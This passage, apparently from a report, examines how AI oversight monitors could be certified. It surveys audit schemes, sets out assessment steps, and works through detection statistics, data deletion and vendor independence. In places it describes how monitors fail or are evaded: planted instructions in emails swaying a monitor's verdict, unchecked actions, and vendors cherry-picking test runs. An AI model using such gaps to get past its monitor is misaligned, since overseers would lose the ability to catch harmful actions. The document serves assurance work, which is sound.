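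Some of the suggested evidence is weak. Under AIS-03, a control on security metrics, auditors confirm that the company tracks figures such as how often its application rejects prompts. Auditors can learn very little about detection from a rejection rate. For example, a monitor that judges 10 million actions a day with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 100,000 of them even on a day with no harmful actions.

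Other controls require better evidence. AIS-05 requires criteria for accepting new versions, so a vendor could require each new model to catch at least as much as the old one before it goes live. Under AIS-06, auditors ask for figures from canary runs, in which a company releases a new version to a few users first, and for proof that the company can restore the old version. An auditor who follows these guidelines should at least see the vendor's own comparison of old and new models, which a SOC 2 auditor need not ask for.

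AIS-09 was written for applications that need protection, such as a chatbot with a filter in front of it. An oversight vendor's product is the filter itself, so it is not obvious how the control applies. One auditor might examine whether the vendor protects its monitor from hostile text in the conversations it reads, while another might examine whether the monitor catches hostile text on behalf of customers. A vendor could meet the control in the first sense and advertise it in the second, and only a carefully written scope would show which sense the auditor meant.

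STAR for AI, the registry that goes with the matrix, was launched by the Alliance in October 2025. At launch, Level 1 again required only a questionnaire, and Level 2 also required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under those terms, even Level 2 involves an outside check of only the management system, and the vendor's answers about filters are still self-reported.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), requires technical tests. Sigman (2026), a manager at Schellman, a firm that audits against the standard, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?* The applicant first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC then identifies gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. Next, AIUC runs the technical tests, which simulate attacks on the working system and check for invented facts, leaked data, unsafe tool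 use, harmful outputs and obedience to hostile instructions. Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sigman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations.

The audit firm does not have to run the tests. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI (the British certification company, not the German agency with the same initials) describes its own part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

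Testing also continues after the certificate is issued. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside testers must check the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice, offensive content and deception, and for outputs beyond the agent's intended purpose. Schellman refers to thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so an agent that passes in January may face somewhat different requirements in October. This is a more serious attempt to keep up with changing software than a yearly check of a management system.

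KPMG obtained a certificate for one of its own agents, aIQ Capture. It told CFO Dive that the agent went through more than 900 tests, including hostile instructions and questions on high-risk subjects, and that they revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. This finding describes severity and can't be converted into a failure rate, because an agent that failed 40 of the 900 tests in minor ways could have received the same finding as one that failed none.

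A more basic difficulty is that AIUC's testers look for an agent that does harm, whereas the most important failure in an oversight service is failing to flag harm done by another system. A broken monitor that answered ALLOW to every request would produce no offensive content, give no dangerous advice and misuse no tools. It could do well on a large part of the tests, unless the testers counted a wrong verdict as a harmful output.

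The tests for hostile instructions are more relevant. Monitors read whatever the agent has read, so text aimed at the agent may also influence the monitor's verdict. If a tester planted an instruction in an email and the monitor then allowed the theft of a customer list, the test would expose a missed detection. A vendor that wanted its AIUC-1 certificate to give customers useful evidence could ask for many such tests, along with harmless cases to measure false alarms.

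Oversight services also appear in AIUC-1 as safeguards for somebody else's agent. The standard requires companies to monitor their AI systems and alert a person to high-risk outputs, and they can presumably meet those requirements by buying a service. The tests then apply to the agent and its monitor together. Suppose testers send 900 hostile requests, the agent refuses 880 by itself, and the monitor stops 18 of the other 20. Only two get through, which is a good result for the customer, but the monitor has faced only 20 cases. Its vendor could truthfully advertise that it "protects an AIUC-1 certified agent", but a buyer would learn almost nothing about the monitor from that claim.

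### AIUC-1 together with SOC 2

On 19 October 2026, Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that AIUC had partnered with the AICPA, the institute behind SOC 2. The two bodies describe their new certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) says that the certification combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 and that the two bodies have launched it. However, the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, says that the certification is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. A vendor that claims to hold it in December 2026 is therefore either in the pilot or making the claim prematurely.

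The combination makes sense because SOC 2 checks how engineers change the agent, which makes each AIUC-1 test result more likely to hold until the next test. If the joint certification keeps AIUC-1's quarterly schedule, a customer would get about four test results a year and an auditor's opinion on what happened between tests.

For an oversight vendor, the joint certification would still have the limits of AIUC-1's tests, and SOC 2 would not make up for them. The AICPA has proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January.

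### A British scheme aimed at detection itself

One public scheme accredits tools based on their accuracy. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can order an online platform to use "accredited technology" to find terrorism content that users post publicly, or child sexual abuse material in public or in private. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, can accredit a tool only if the tool meets minimum standards of accuracy, which a government minister approves and publishes after taking Ofcom's advice.

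Unlike in AIC4, the vendor does not decide how accurate its tool must be, and a tool that misses too much should fail even if the vendor's records are in order. The standards would have to limit false alarms as well as misses, because a tool that flagged every message would miss nothing.

Ofcom consulted on the standards from December 2024 to March 2025, and its proposals show how hard it is to avoid relying on documents. They centred on an audit in which assessors score evidence supplied by the tool's developer, with independent performance testing as a possible addition. Independent testing is difficult for child abuse images because possessing them is a crime, so very few testers could lawfully hold a set. Until the minister has approved standards, Ofcom cannot accredit a tool or order a platform to use one.

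The scheme concerns two kinds of illegal content on social networks, messaging services and search engines, so it would not cover the oversight of AI agents in any case. Both kinds have legal definitions, which make it much easier to judge whether a tool was right. No law defines what counts as a harmful action by a company's payment agent, and two customers of the same monitor could reasonably disagree about it.

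### Which oversight vendors hold a certificate?

Besides itself, KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as holders of AIUC-1 certificates. Fin sells a customer service agent, Harvey sells AI tools for lawyers, and Cursor and Lovable sell coding tools. None of them is an oversight vendor, though KPMG's list is not complete.

Some companies that sell AI oversight alongside other services hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AWS announced one in November 2024 for Amazon Bedrock, its platform for using AI models, and three other services. Bedrock includes content filters called Guardrails, so the certificate covered an oversight product as part of a larger platform. It could not have covered the policy checks in AgentCore, AWS's agent gateway, because they did not exist yet. A customer who wants to rely on the certificate for those checks needs to check whether its current scope includes AgentCore.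 Even if it does, the certifier will have assessed how AWS manages its AI services, not how much the filters catch.

The table below compares the schemes. Only the British one has a minimum accuracy as its purpose.

| Scheme | What is assessed | Who assesses | How often | Is a detection rate certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | The vendor's controls for machine learning, including its own analysis of robustness | An auditor hired by the vendor | No fixed interval; BSI advises customers to ask for reports regularly, for example yearly | No, though the report may describe one |
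| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's AI management system | A certification body | Three-year certificate with checks at least yearly | No |
| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | Controls for AI services, including filters and red-teaming | The vendor itself at Level 1; at Level 2, also an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | The matrix calls for an independent assessment at least yearly | No |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's safeguards, and its behaviour under attack | AIUC runs the tests; a separate firm does the audit | Tests at least every three months | No |
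| AICPA and AIUC certification | SOC 2 controls together with AIUC-1 | An accounting firm for the SOC 2 part | In pilot; full launch expected in early 2027 | Neither component includes one |
| UK accredited technology | The accuracy of tools that find terrorism content or child sexual abuse material | Ofcom or a body it appoints | Depends on the final standards | A minimum accuracy is the aim |

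## How would a certifier assess an oversight service, step by step?

No public scheme appears to certify a whole hosted oversight service, including its detection, human reviewers and deletion of customer data. The closest is a test method from NSS Labs, a company that tests security products. It covers what NSS Labs calls AI Protection Systems, which sit outside a model or agent, apply guardrails and monitor interactions. NSS Labs doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to tune their products to the test. F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell such products, supported the company's white paper on testing guardrails, according to IT Brief UK's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026). A good test result would show how well a product protects AI systems, but probably not whether its vendor deletes customer data on time.

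The criteria for a certificate must also exist beforehand, according to a definition in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* by NTIA, a US government agency. The certifier of an oversight service would have to write and publish the criteria, or nobody could judge the certificate's value.

A certifier could still build a workable procedure from methods used in auditing, AI evaluation and product testing. The six steps below illustrate one for the hypothetical monitor that judges 10 million agent actions a day, with a claimed detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

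### 1. Turn the marketing into testable claims

Suppose the vendor claims on its website, "Our monitor stops harmful agent behaviour in real time." Nobody can test this claim because its terms are too vague. "Stops" might mean that the monitor flags an action, returns a DENY or prevents the action, which AI Guard does only with blocking turned on. "Harmful" could mean almost anything, and "real time" doesn't specify a maximum delay.

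NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that they define precisely what they are measuring, state what they leave out, and measure its components separately. The guidance concerns automated tests of models and leaves red-teaming and agent tests to other documents, but NAAIMES notes that the same practices suit many agent tests. Following it, the certifier and the vendor might arrive at this claim:

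> Between 1 and 31 March, version 4.2 of the monitor, at a threshold of 0.7, returned DENY within 200 milliseconds for at least 95% of the harmful actions in the certifier's test set and for at most 1% of the harmless ones. An action is harmful if it sends customer data to an unapproved address, deletes a production database or exposes a password. The test set contained English-language sessions from coding and customer support agents.

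This is still too generous to the vendor, because it combines three kinds of harm in one rate. Suppose the test set holds 900 data leaks, 50 deletions and 50 exposed passwords. A monitor that caught every leak but only half of the deletions and exposed passwords would score 950 out of 1,000, the advertised 95%. A customer who bought it mainly to protect databases would have a monitor that missed half of the deletions in the test. The claim should therefore give a rate for each kind of harm.

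The vendor may not like the result, because it would not work as a slogan. It might prefer to submit only its security claims and leave its claim to detect harmful behaviour on the website, next to the certificate. A careful certifier would require the vendor either to submit the detection claim or to state beside the certificate that nobody has assessed it.

### 2. Fix the scope

For an oversight service, the scope should name settings, languages, kinds of agent and suppliers as well as versions, sites and dates. Product testers already write narrow scopes. AV-Comparatives' *Operational Technology Protection Certification 2026* (2026), from a security software testing laboratory, states that its results hold only for the product versions and configurations tested. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, argues for testing guardrails in the context and language in which people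 will use them. A bank whose agents work in Spanish should not assume that a rate measured on English sessions applies to them.

An assessment can be accurate about one part of a company and still mislead readers about the whole. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error. In one form they describe, the auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere. An oversight vendor could make this mistake easy by offering large customers a slower, more capable monitor and everyone else a cheap one, then submitting only the better one for assessment.

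The parts of a service can also work well separately but not together. If the fast classifier in a two-stage monitor like AI Guard passes on only 80% of harmful actions, and the larger model catches 99% of those it receives, the service catches about 79%. A certifier who tested only the larger model would report 99%, overstating what the service catches for customers. The scope should therefore cover the complete route from the agent's request to the verdict and, where people review alerts, to their decision.

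Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to give a reason for every exclusion, such as limited resources or refused access. If the certifier leaves out a review centre in another country, customers should be able to tell whether the centre handles none of their data or the vendor wouldn't let the certifier in.

### 3. Agree access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses three levels of access to AI models. With black-box access, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's probabilities and system prompts. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), training data and design documents. The framework came out of workshops with experts from AI companies, evaluators and government, and Google supported the project.

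For the invented monitor, black-box access would be an ordinary customer account. Grey-box access would add raw scores, thresholds, the instructions given to the monitor's models, version histories and logs. White-box access may be unavailable, since a vendor that rents its models from Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't have the weights. The certifier would need the model supplier's agreement as well as the vendor's.

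More access brings more risk. Hurel and colleagues rate the danger of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results, which can reveal a system's known weaknesses. In an oversight assessment, those results show what the monitor misses. Their recommended safeguards include credentials that expire automatically, logs of the evaluators' sessions and contract terms on destroying data afterwards. A certifier also has to protect the vendor's customers, whose source code and passwords may be in the service's logs. It could work with redacted logs on the vendor's premises and create its own sessions wherever it doesn't need real ones.

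Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test cases without consent. But an oversight service normally records everything it checks, and its staff look at whatever it flags. If the certifier sends 1,000 harmful cases, the vendor will have a copy of most of the test. The vendor could exempt the certifier's account from logging and review, but then the certifier would be testing a service that no customer receives. It is probably better to use an account that looks like any other customer's, accept that the vendor will see the cases, and write new ones for the next assessment.

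### 4. Gather the evidence

The certifier can start with documents, because they are quick to read and help identify what to examine next. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes several ways outsiders check AI developers' safety work. One is a methodology review, in which they examine whether a test measures what the developer says it measures. Reviewers of the monitor might find that the vendor wrote all its harmful cases with one language model, so the cases resemble each other more than real incidents do. This kind of review won't reveal errors made while running the test, and the system may not work as its documents describe.

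The certifier can then repeat part of the vendor's own test, which Frontier Model Forum calls replication. If the vendor reported 950 catches out of 1,000 and the certifier gets 946, the difference could easily come from the randomness of language models. If the certifier gets 870, the gap needs an explanation, perhaps a scoring mistake or a different version of the monitor. Replication won't reveal whether the vendor's cases were too easy, so the certifier also needs its own cases and has to work out statistically how many.

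The certifier must also decide which of the monitor's verdicts were right. With thousands of sessions to mark, it will probably use a language model for most of them. NAAIMES says it is important to compare automated marking with human judgements on a representative sample. This comparison is even more important for an oversight service, because if the same model does both the monitoring and the marking, it may miss the same harmful action twice and count the miss as a correct verdict.

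Logs show how the monitor handled actions that were not part of a test. The certifier should choose its own sample from a complete list, since a vendor could pick favorable entries. It should also compare the number of requests with the number of verdicts. If customers' agents sent 10 million requests in a day and the monitor returned 9.9 million verdicts, 100,000 actions went unchecked. Assuming that harmful actions were no more common among them, a monitor that catches 95% of what it evaluates caught about 94% overall. But if most of the unchecked actions came from one customer's agents during a busy hour, that customer had almost no monitoring during that hour. The comparison is much stronger if the number of requests comes from the customers' own records, because the vendor's system may fail to log the same requests that it fails to check.

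Interviews can explain why the records look the way they do. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a prototype procedure with interview questions for each role, a grid for grading a system's development, and a report template. They tried it on two AI systems and interviewed 11 people involved in them. One system tagged business documents at a large private firm, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinion of the procedure.

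The interviews uncovered problems that a performance test would have missed. The document tool existed partly because managers wanted to show that the firm was doing something with AI, and its makers had not properly consulted its intended users. The tool was never deployed. In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people later in the process but had no way to find out.

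Kim and colleagues also learned practical lessons that an oversight certifier could use. Staff had left both projects, and those who remained struggled to recall early decisions, so it helps to interview people soon after the work. Some people held several roles. Non-technical staff found some questions hard to answer, which suggests that a certifier should ask a night-shift reviewer "What do you do when 40 alerts arrive together?" rather than "How do you ensure effective escalation?" Some of the experts pointed out that companies that build on somebody else's model, as many oversight vendors do, may need different roles and stages from those in the prototype.

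The evidence for the method is thin. The researchers ran both trials themselves and collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system, so the trials tested the interviews far more than the grading of results. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Oversight vendors may be more willing, since their business depends on trust and their customers ask for proof, but a vendor with a weak monitor has a strong reason to refuse.

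### 5. Decide, and word the conclusion

The certifier should write down what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Otherwise, if the monitor scores 94.6% against a required 95%, the certifier will be tempted to reclassify a few borderline cases as harmless. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and success criteria in advance for this reason. They would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and have its objections recorded, but not negotiate the conclusion.

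Kim and colleagues give each system one of four grades, with wording borrowed from financial auditing. The lowest is "inadequate access", and the other three are for systems that fall short of baseline expectations, meet them, or also follow best practice. A separate grade for inadequate access is a good idea. A certifier who could not see the deletion records should say so prominently, because a report that omitted deletion would look much like one in which the certifier had found no problem.

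A single grade suits an oversight service less well. A vendor with excellent security and mediocre detection might come out as "good", which would mislead exactly the customers who cared about detection. It's better to give a separate conclusion for each claim, at the strength that the evidence allows. One report could then contain both of these sentences:

> In our opinion, version 4.2 returned DENY for 953 of the 1,000 harmful actions in our test set, under the conditions described in section 2.

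> Nothing came to our attention to suggest that human reviewers took longer than 15 minutes to respond to urgent alerts between January and March.

The first is a positive conclusion from a test the certifier ran. The second gives only limited assurance, perhaps because the certifier read a few weeks of response records and interviewed two reviewers. The report should also make clear who did the measuring. The audit firm BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, distinguishes the party responsible for the subject, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work and the practitioner. A vendor may fill the first three roles. A certifier can reasonably conclude either "the certifier measured 95%" or "the certifier found no error in the vendor's measurement of 95%", but customers can rely much more heavily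 on the certifier's own measurement.

### 6. Set the conditions for withdrawal

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and the changes that require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until it had completed a review. They admit that there is no agreement yet on which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. For the invented monitor, the triggers might include a new detection model, a higher threshold, a new model supplier, a change of owner, and any incident in which the monitor missed a harmful action that customers would reasonably have expected it to catch.

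Conventional product certification has similar rules. According to AI CERTs, the service terms of the safety certification company UL provide for three-year certificates with annual visits, and product changes can lead to suspension without notice. After withdrawal, the manufacturer has to remove UL's mark. An oversight certifier would also need a way to tell existing customers about a suspension or withdrawal, since they have no reason to revisit the vendor's sales page. It could require the vendor to notify them within a day or two, and could keep a public register in case the vendor doesn't.

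### How deep should the assessment go?

The same six steps could take three weeks or three years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how thorough an audit was. At higher levels, auditors see more, take less on trust and look harder for deliberate deception.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Estimated cost |
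|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus some internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documentation and practice; any intentional concealment | Achievable now | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, internal documents, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
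| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

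Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures loose and very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and UL Solutions. These contributors know the work well, and some of their employers would gain if audits became standard.

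Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical monitor ran its detection test five times and published only the best result. An AAL-1 audit would probably miss this, because auditors at that level largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, auditors sample testing logs and rerun some of the tests, so they would have a good chance of finding the other four runs. If the vendor had deleted all records of those runs, an AAL-2 audit could miss them too.

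The levels were made for companies that build frontier models and would need several changes to suit an oversight vendor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the developer as a whole, partly because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside uses it. An oversight vendor mostly creates risk through the service it sells, so the audit can concentrate on that service. However, it would also have to cover the model suppliers on which the service's verdicts depend.

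The tests would also differ. At AAL-1, auditors of a frontier developer can switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests to see what the underlying model can do. An oversight vendor's product is the classifier itself, so auditors would instead need to vary its threshold and see its raw scores. At the higher levels, auditors of developers also account for computing power to find secret training runs. Auditors of an oversight vendor would learn more by accounting for requests to find actions that went unchecked.

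Small vendors would struggle with these prices even more than with the cost of a C5 audit. At one cent per check, the invented monitor could pay for the more expensive AAL-1 audit with six days of revenue, or a $1 million AAL-2 audit with ten. A startup with 100,000 checks a day would need 300 days of revenue for the cheapest AAL-1 audit. A narrower engagement should cost less, since a certifier who tests one monitor doesn't have to check whether a model helps with biological weapons. But the levels also show that a cheaper certificate verifies less. A few weeks of outside testing can produce a useful detection figure, but claims about deletion or contracts need internal evidence, and audits below AAL-2 gather little of it.

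### Which evidence supports which claim?

The table applies this to the five groups of claims a vendor might want certified. The last column lists what would remain uncertain after a competent assessment at roughly AAL-2.

| Claim | What a certifier can check from outside | What needs access inside | What stays a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Public interfaces, encryption of traffic, whether one test account can reach another's data | Samples of access and change records, system settings, deeper security tests | That staff with high-level access don't misuse it, and that records outside the sample are no worse |
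| Customer data handling | Published terms, whether deleted sessions disappear from the customer's screen | Searches of databases and backups, contracts with suppliers, training records | That no copy exists in a place the vendor didn't list or a supplier didn't open |
| Detection performance | Verdicts on the certifier's own harmful and harmless cases | Raw scores, thresholds, all the vendor's test runs, past incidents | That the monitor will do as well on new kinds of harm |
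| Availability and response | Response times, outages, behaviour above the request limit, reviewers' reaction to staged alerts | Counts of unchecked requests, staff rotas, records of slow responses | That reviewers will cope when many customers need them at once |
| Independence from the AI it watches | Public ownership records, products the vendor's parent company sells | Shareholder lists, contracts, revenue by source, the models used for each verdict | That there are no secret agreements, and that different models don't share weaknesses |

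Certifiers can measure detection from outside the service better than almost anything else in the table. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers and SOC 2 auditors already have access to documents and staff. They mainly lack a set of test cases and a reason to send them to the service.

### Did the vendor really delete the data?

To confirm the claim "We delete your data after 30 days", a certifier would have to show that no copy remains. A search can disprove the claim by finding one leftover session, but it can't confirm the claim because copies may remain in places the certifier didn't search. An oversight service may send a flagged session from its main database to a reviewer's ticket, a Slack message, an outside model provider, a backup and perhaps a set of training examples.

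The certifier should therefore ask for a diagram showing everywhere a customer's session data can go, and turn the promise into a list: 30 days for the main database and the review tool, 90 days for backups, no retention by model providers, and no use in training. The list should also include any records the law requires the vendor to keep longer.

The certifier could then plant marked data by sending 300 sessions, each with a unique invented phrase, from an account that looks like any other. Some sessions contain staged harmful actions, so that they trigger alerts and reach the same systems as real incidents. Before the 30 days are up, the certifier watches the vendor's engineers search for the phrases. Without this check, an empty result later could just mean that the search doesn't work. The search may also find copies in places missing from the diagram. After 30 days the engineers search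 again, and after 90 days they restore a recent backup and search that too.

The number of planted sessions limits which faults the certifier can detect. If the vendor's deletion program misses 1% of sessions at random, the chance that all 300 planted sessions are deleted is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the certifier would very likely notice the fault. If the program misses one in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that the certifier finds nothing. In a service that stored 10 million sessions a day, that second fault would leave 1,000 sessions undeleted every day. Deletion records might reveal a fault that the planted sessions missed, for example by showing jobs that stopped halfway.

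A vendor's promise not to train on the text it receives is harder to check. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors put canary data, meaning distinctive marked text, into their test sets to detect later whether a company trained a model on them. A certifier could use its 300 phrases this way and see whether a later version of the monitor completes one of them. If it does, the vendor has almost certainly broken its promise. A negative result shows little, because a model can learn from a text without repeating it, and a monitor that returns only a score can't repeat anything. The vendor's list of training sources is better evidence, provided it is complete.

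A vendor can make its deletion promise easier to verify by encrypting each customer's data with a separate key and destroying the key at the end. Forgotten copies then become unreadable, even in old backups. The certifier can check that the vendor destroyed the key and its copies, which is much less work than finding every session. Destroying the key doesn't protect text that someone had already decrypted and pasted elsewhere, such as into a Slack channel.

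After these steps, the certifier might fairly conclude, "We found none of our 300 marked sessions in the six systems listed, after the stated periods. We did not examine the model providers' servers." Shortening this to "The vendor deletes all customer data" would be wrong, because the certifier doesn't know whether a reviewer took a screenshot or a model provider kept a copy.

### Is the monitor independent of the model's maker?

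Suppose the vendor also advertises "independent oversight", and most of its customers' agents run on a model from one company, here called the maker. "Independent" could refer to the vendor's ownership, its contracts or the models inside its monitor, and the certifier would need different evidence for each.

Ownership is the easiest to check, though it changes often in this market. The Agent Security Index, a small online directory, lists 102 tools for securing AI agents and marks 28 as acquired or owned by a parent company. A parent company matters here only if it also makes models. The directory's page *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* includes a former CalypsoAI product now owned by F5, which sells network security, and guardrails from Amazon and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models. The certifier would look up the vendor's owners and then ask for a full list of shareholders,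 because public records may not show that the model maker holds 8% of a private company or can appoint a director.

A vendor can depend on the maker through contracts even if they share no ownership. The vendor may rent the maker's model, resell its products or rely on it for data, as Expel relies on Anthropic for records of what Claude users do. The certifier should check these agreements for terms that would discourage the vendor from reporting bad news. For example, a contract might let the maker end it at 30 days' notice, give the vendor a discount as long as the maker's model remains the default, or forbid the vendor to publish comparisons.

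Revenue matters for the same reason. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of annual fees to judge whether one client threatens an auditor's independence. No such benchmark exists for oversight vendors, but if the maker provides 30% of the vendor's income, customers should know.

To check for shared models, the certifier needs a list of every model that takes part in a verdict, including substitutes. The monitor might use another company's model for the first check and the maker's model for the final decision, but use the maker's model for both when the other is unavailable. Its operator could still advertise "two models from different companies". The certifier could use the logs to find out how often the maker's model did both jobs, and whether this happened mostly at busy times.

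Even models from different companies may make the same mistakes, since developers train on much of the same public text. The certifier could insert the same 200 harmful actions into sessions run by an agent from the monitor's maker and by a rival's agent, then compare how many the monitor misses. If it misses 30 in the maker's sessions and 12 in the rival's, it may be biased in favor of its maker's agent. If the numbers are similar, it may have no such bias, or it may miss the same kinds of harmful action in both.

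The certifier would do best to make three statements in its conclusion instead of using the word "independent": that the maker held no shares in the vendor on 31 March; that none of the contracts examined lets the maker see, change or delay a verdict; and that at least one other company's model took part in 99.2% of verdicts between January and March. If the maker bought the vendor on 1 April, the vendor would have to tell the certifier that day, even if the contracts and models stayed the same, because a change of owner is a listed condition for withdrawal.

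## Can outside testing show how well the service detects harmful behaviour?

To measure detection, a certifier sends the monitor cases with known right answers and counts the wrong verdicts. How much this shows depends on the number of cases and how closely they resemble what customers' agents do. The certifier can calculate how many cases it needs, but the resemblance is much harder to establish, and for harmful actions nobody can establish it fully.

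### What 400 cases can show

Suppose the certifier sends the invented monitor 400 harmful actions and it catches 380. That is exactly the advertised 95%, but another 400 actions of the same kind might have produced 374 catches, or 386. A confidence interval shows how much a result could vary by chance. For counts like these, statisticians often use an interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If n is the number of cases, r is the observed rate and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the two ends of the interval are:

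> (r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With r = 0.95 and n = 400, the interval runs from 92.4% to 96.7%. If the certifier repeated the whole test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the intervals would contain the monitor's true detection rate for cases of that kind.

A simpler formula, r ± z √(r(1 − r)/n), fails when a monitor catches all or nearly all cases. For a monitor that caught all 400, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, implying no uncertainty. Wilson's interval runs from 99.0% to 100%. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, used Wilson intervals when testing a commercial text filter because the simpler kind is unreliable with a few hundred cases.

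A score of 380 out of 400 therefore supports the claim "at least 92.4%", not "at least 95%". Even 953 catches out of 1,000 give an interval from 93.8% to 96.4%. The monitor would have to catch 964 of the 1,000 for the whole interval to be above 95%, so a vendor whose monitor truly catches 95% should advertise a somewhat lower figure.

The interval widens quickly for small groups. If 50 of the test cases are database deletions and the monitor catches 47 of them, the interval for deletions runs from 83.8% to 97.9%. To give a useful rate for each kind of harm, a certifier needs several hundred cases of each.

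### How many cases without a miss?

A customer with more at stake may want to know that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions. The certifier can calculate how many test cases the monitor would have to catch in a row to support that claim.

Let p be the chance that the monitor misses any one case. It catches a single case with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier wants a test that a monitor with a miss rate of p or worse would pass at most 5% of the time, so it needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

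> n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Cases the monitor must catch without a miss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of cases needed with no misses is about 3 divided by p. A test with one miss needs 473 cases to support the same claim as 299 cases with none. The 5% is the chance that a bad monitor passes. The chance that a monitor which passed is bad also depends on how common bad monitors are.

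The formula assumes that the certifier draws its cases at random from the same population as the harmful actions that customers will face. Otherwise p in the test and p in real use are different numbers. It also assumes that the cases are independent. If a certifier writes 30 scenarios and has a language model rephrase each one ten times, it has 300 cases but perhaps little more evidence than 30 would give. Sending the same cases again doesn't help either, though it shows whether the monitor is consistent. When Tuzhykov ran 2,332 cases three times, 3.2% of them received a different decision in at least one run.

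### Why most alerts are false

Real harmful actions are rare, and this changes what the two error rates mean for a customer. If 100 of the 10 million actions that the invented monitor judges each day are harmful, a typical day looks like this:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99,999 | 100,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,906 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

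Only about one alert in a thousand is real. At one minute per alert, reviewing a day's alerts would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts, and together they would find 95 harmful actions. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

Catching more of the harmful actions would barely help, because a monitor that caught all 100 would still raise a thousand false alarms for each one. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 105,000. A second check can help a great deal. If a slower model dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real alerts, about one in 12 of the remaining alerts would be real, provided the second model didn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

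The problem appears even when harm is more common than this. Using cautious assumptions, Tuzhykov calculated that if one message in 100 were harmful, as few as 8% of the filter's alerts about social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) might be correct.

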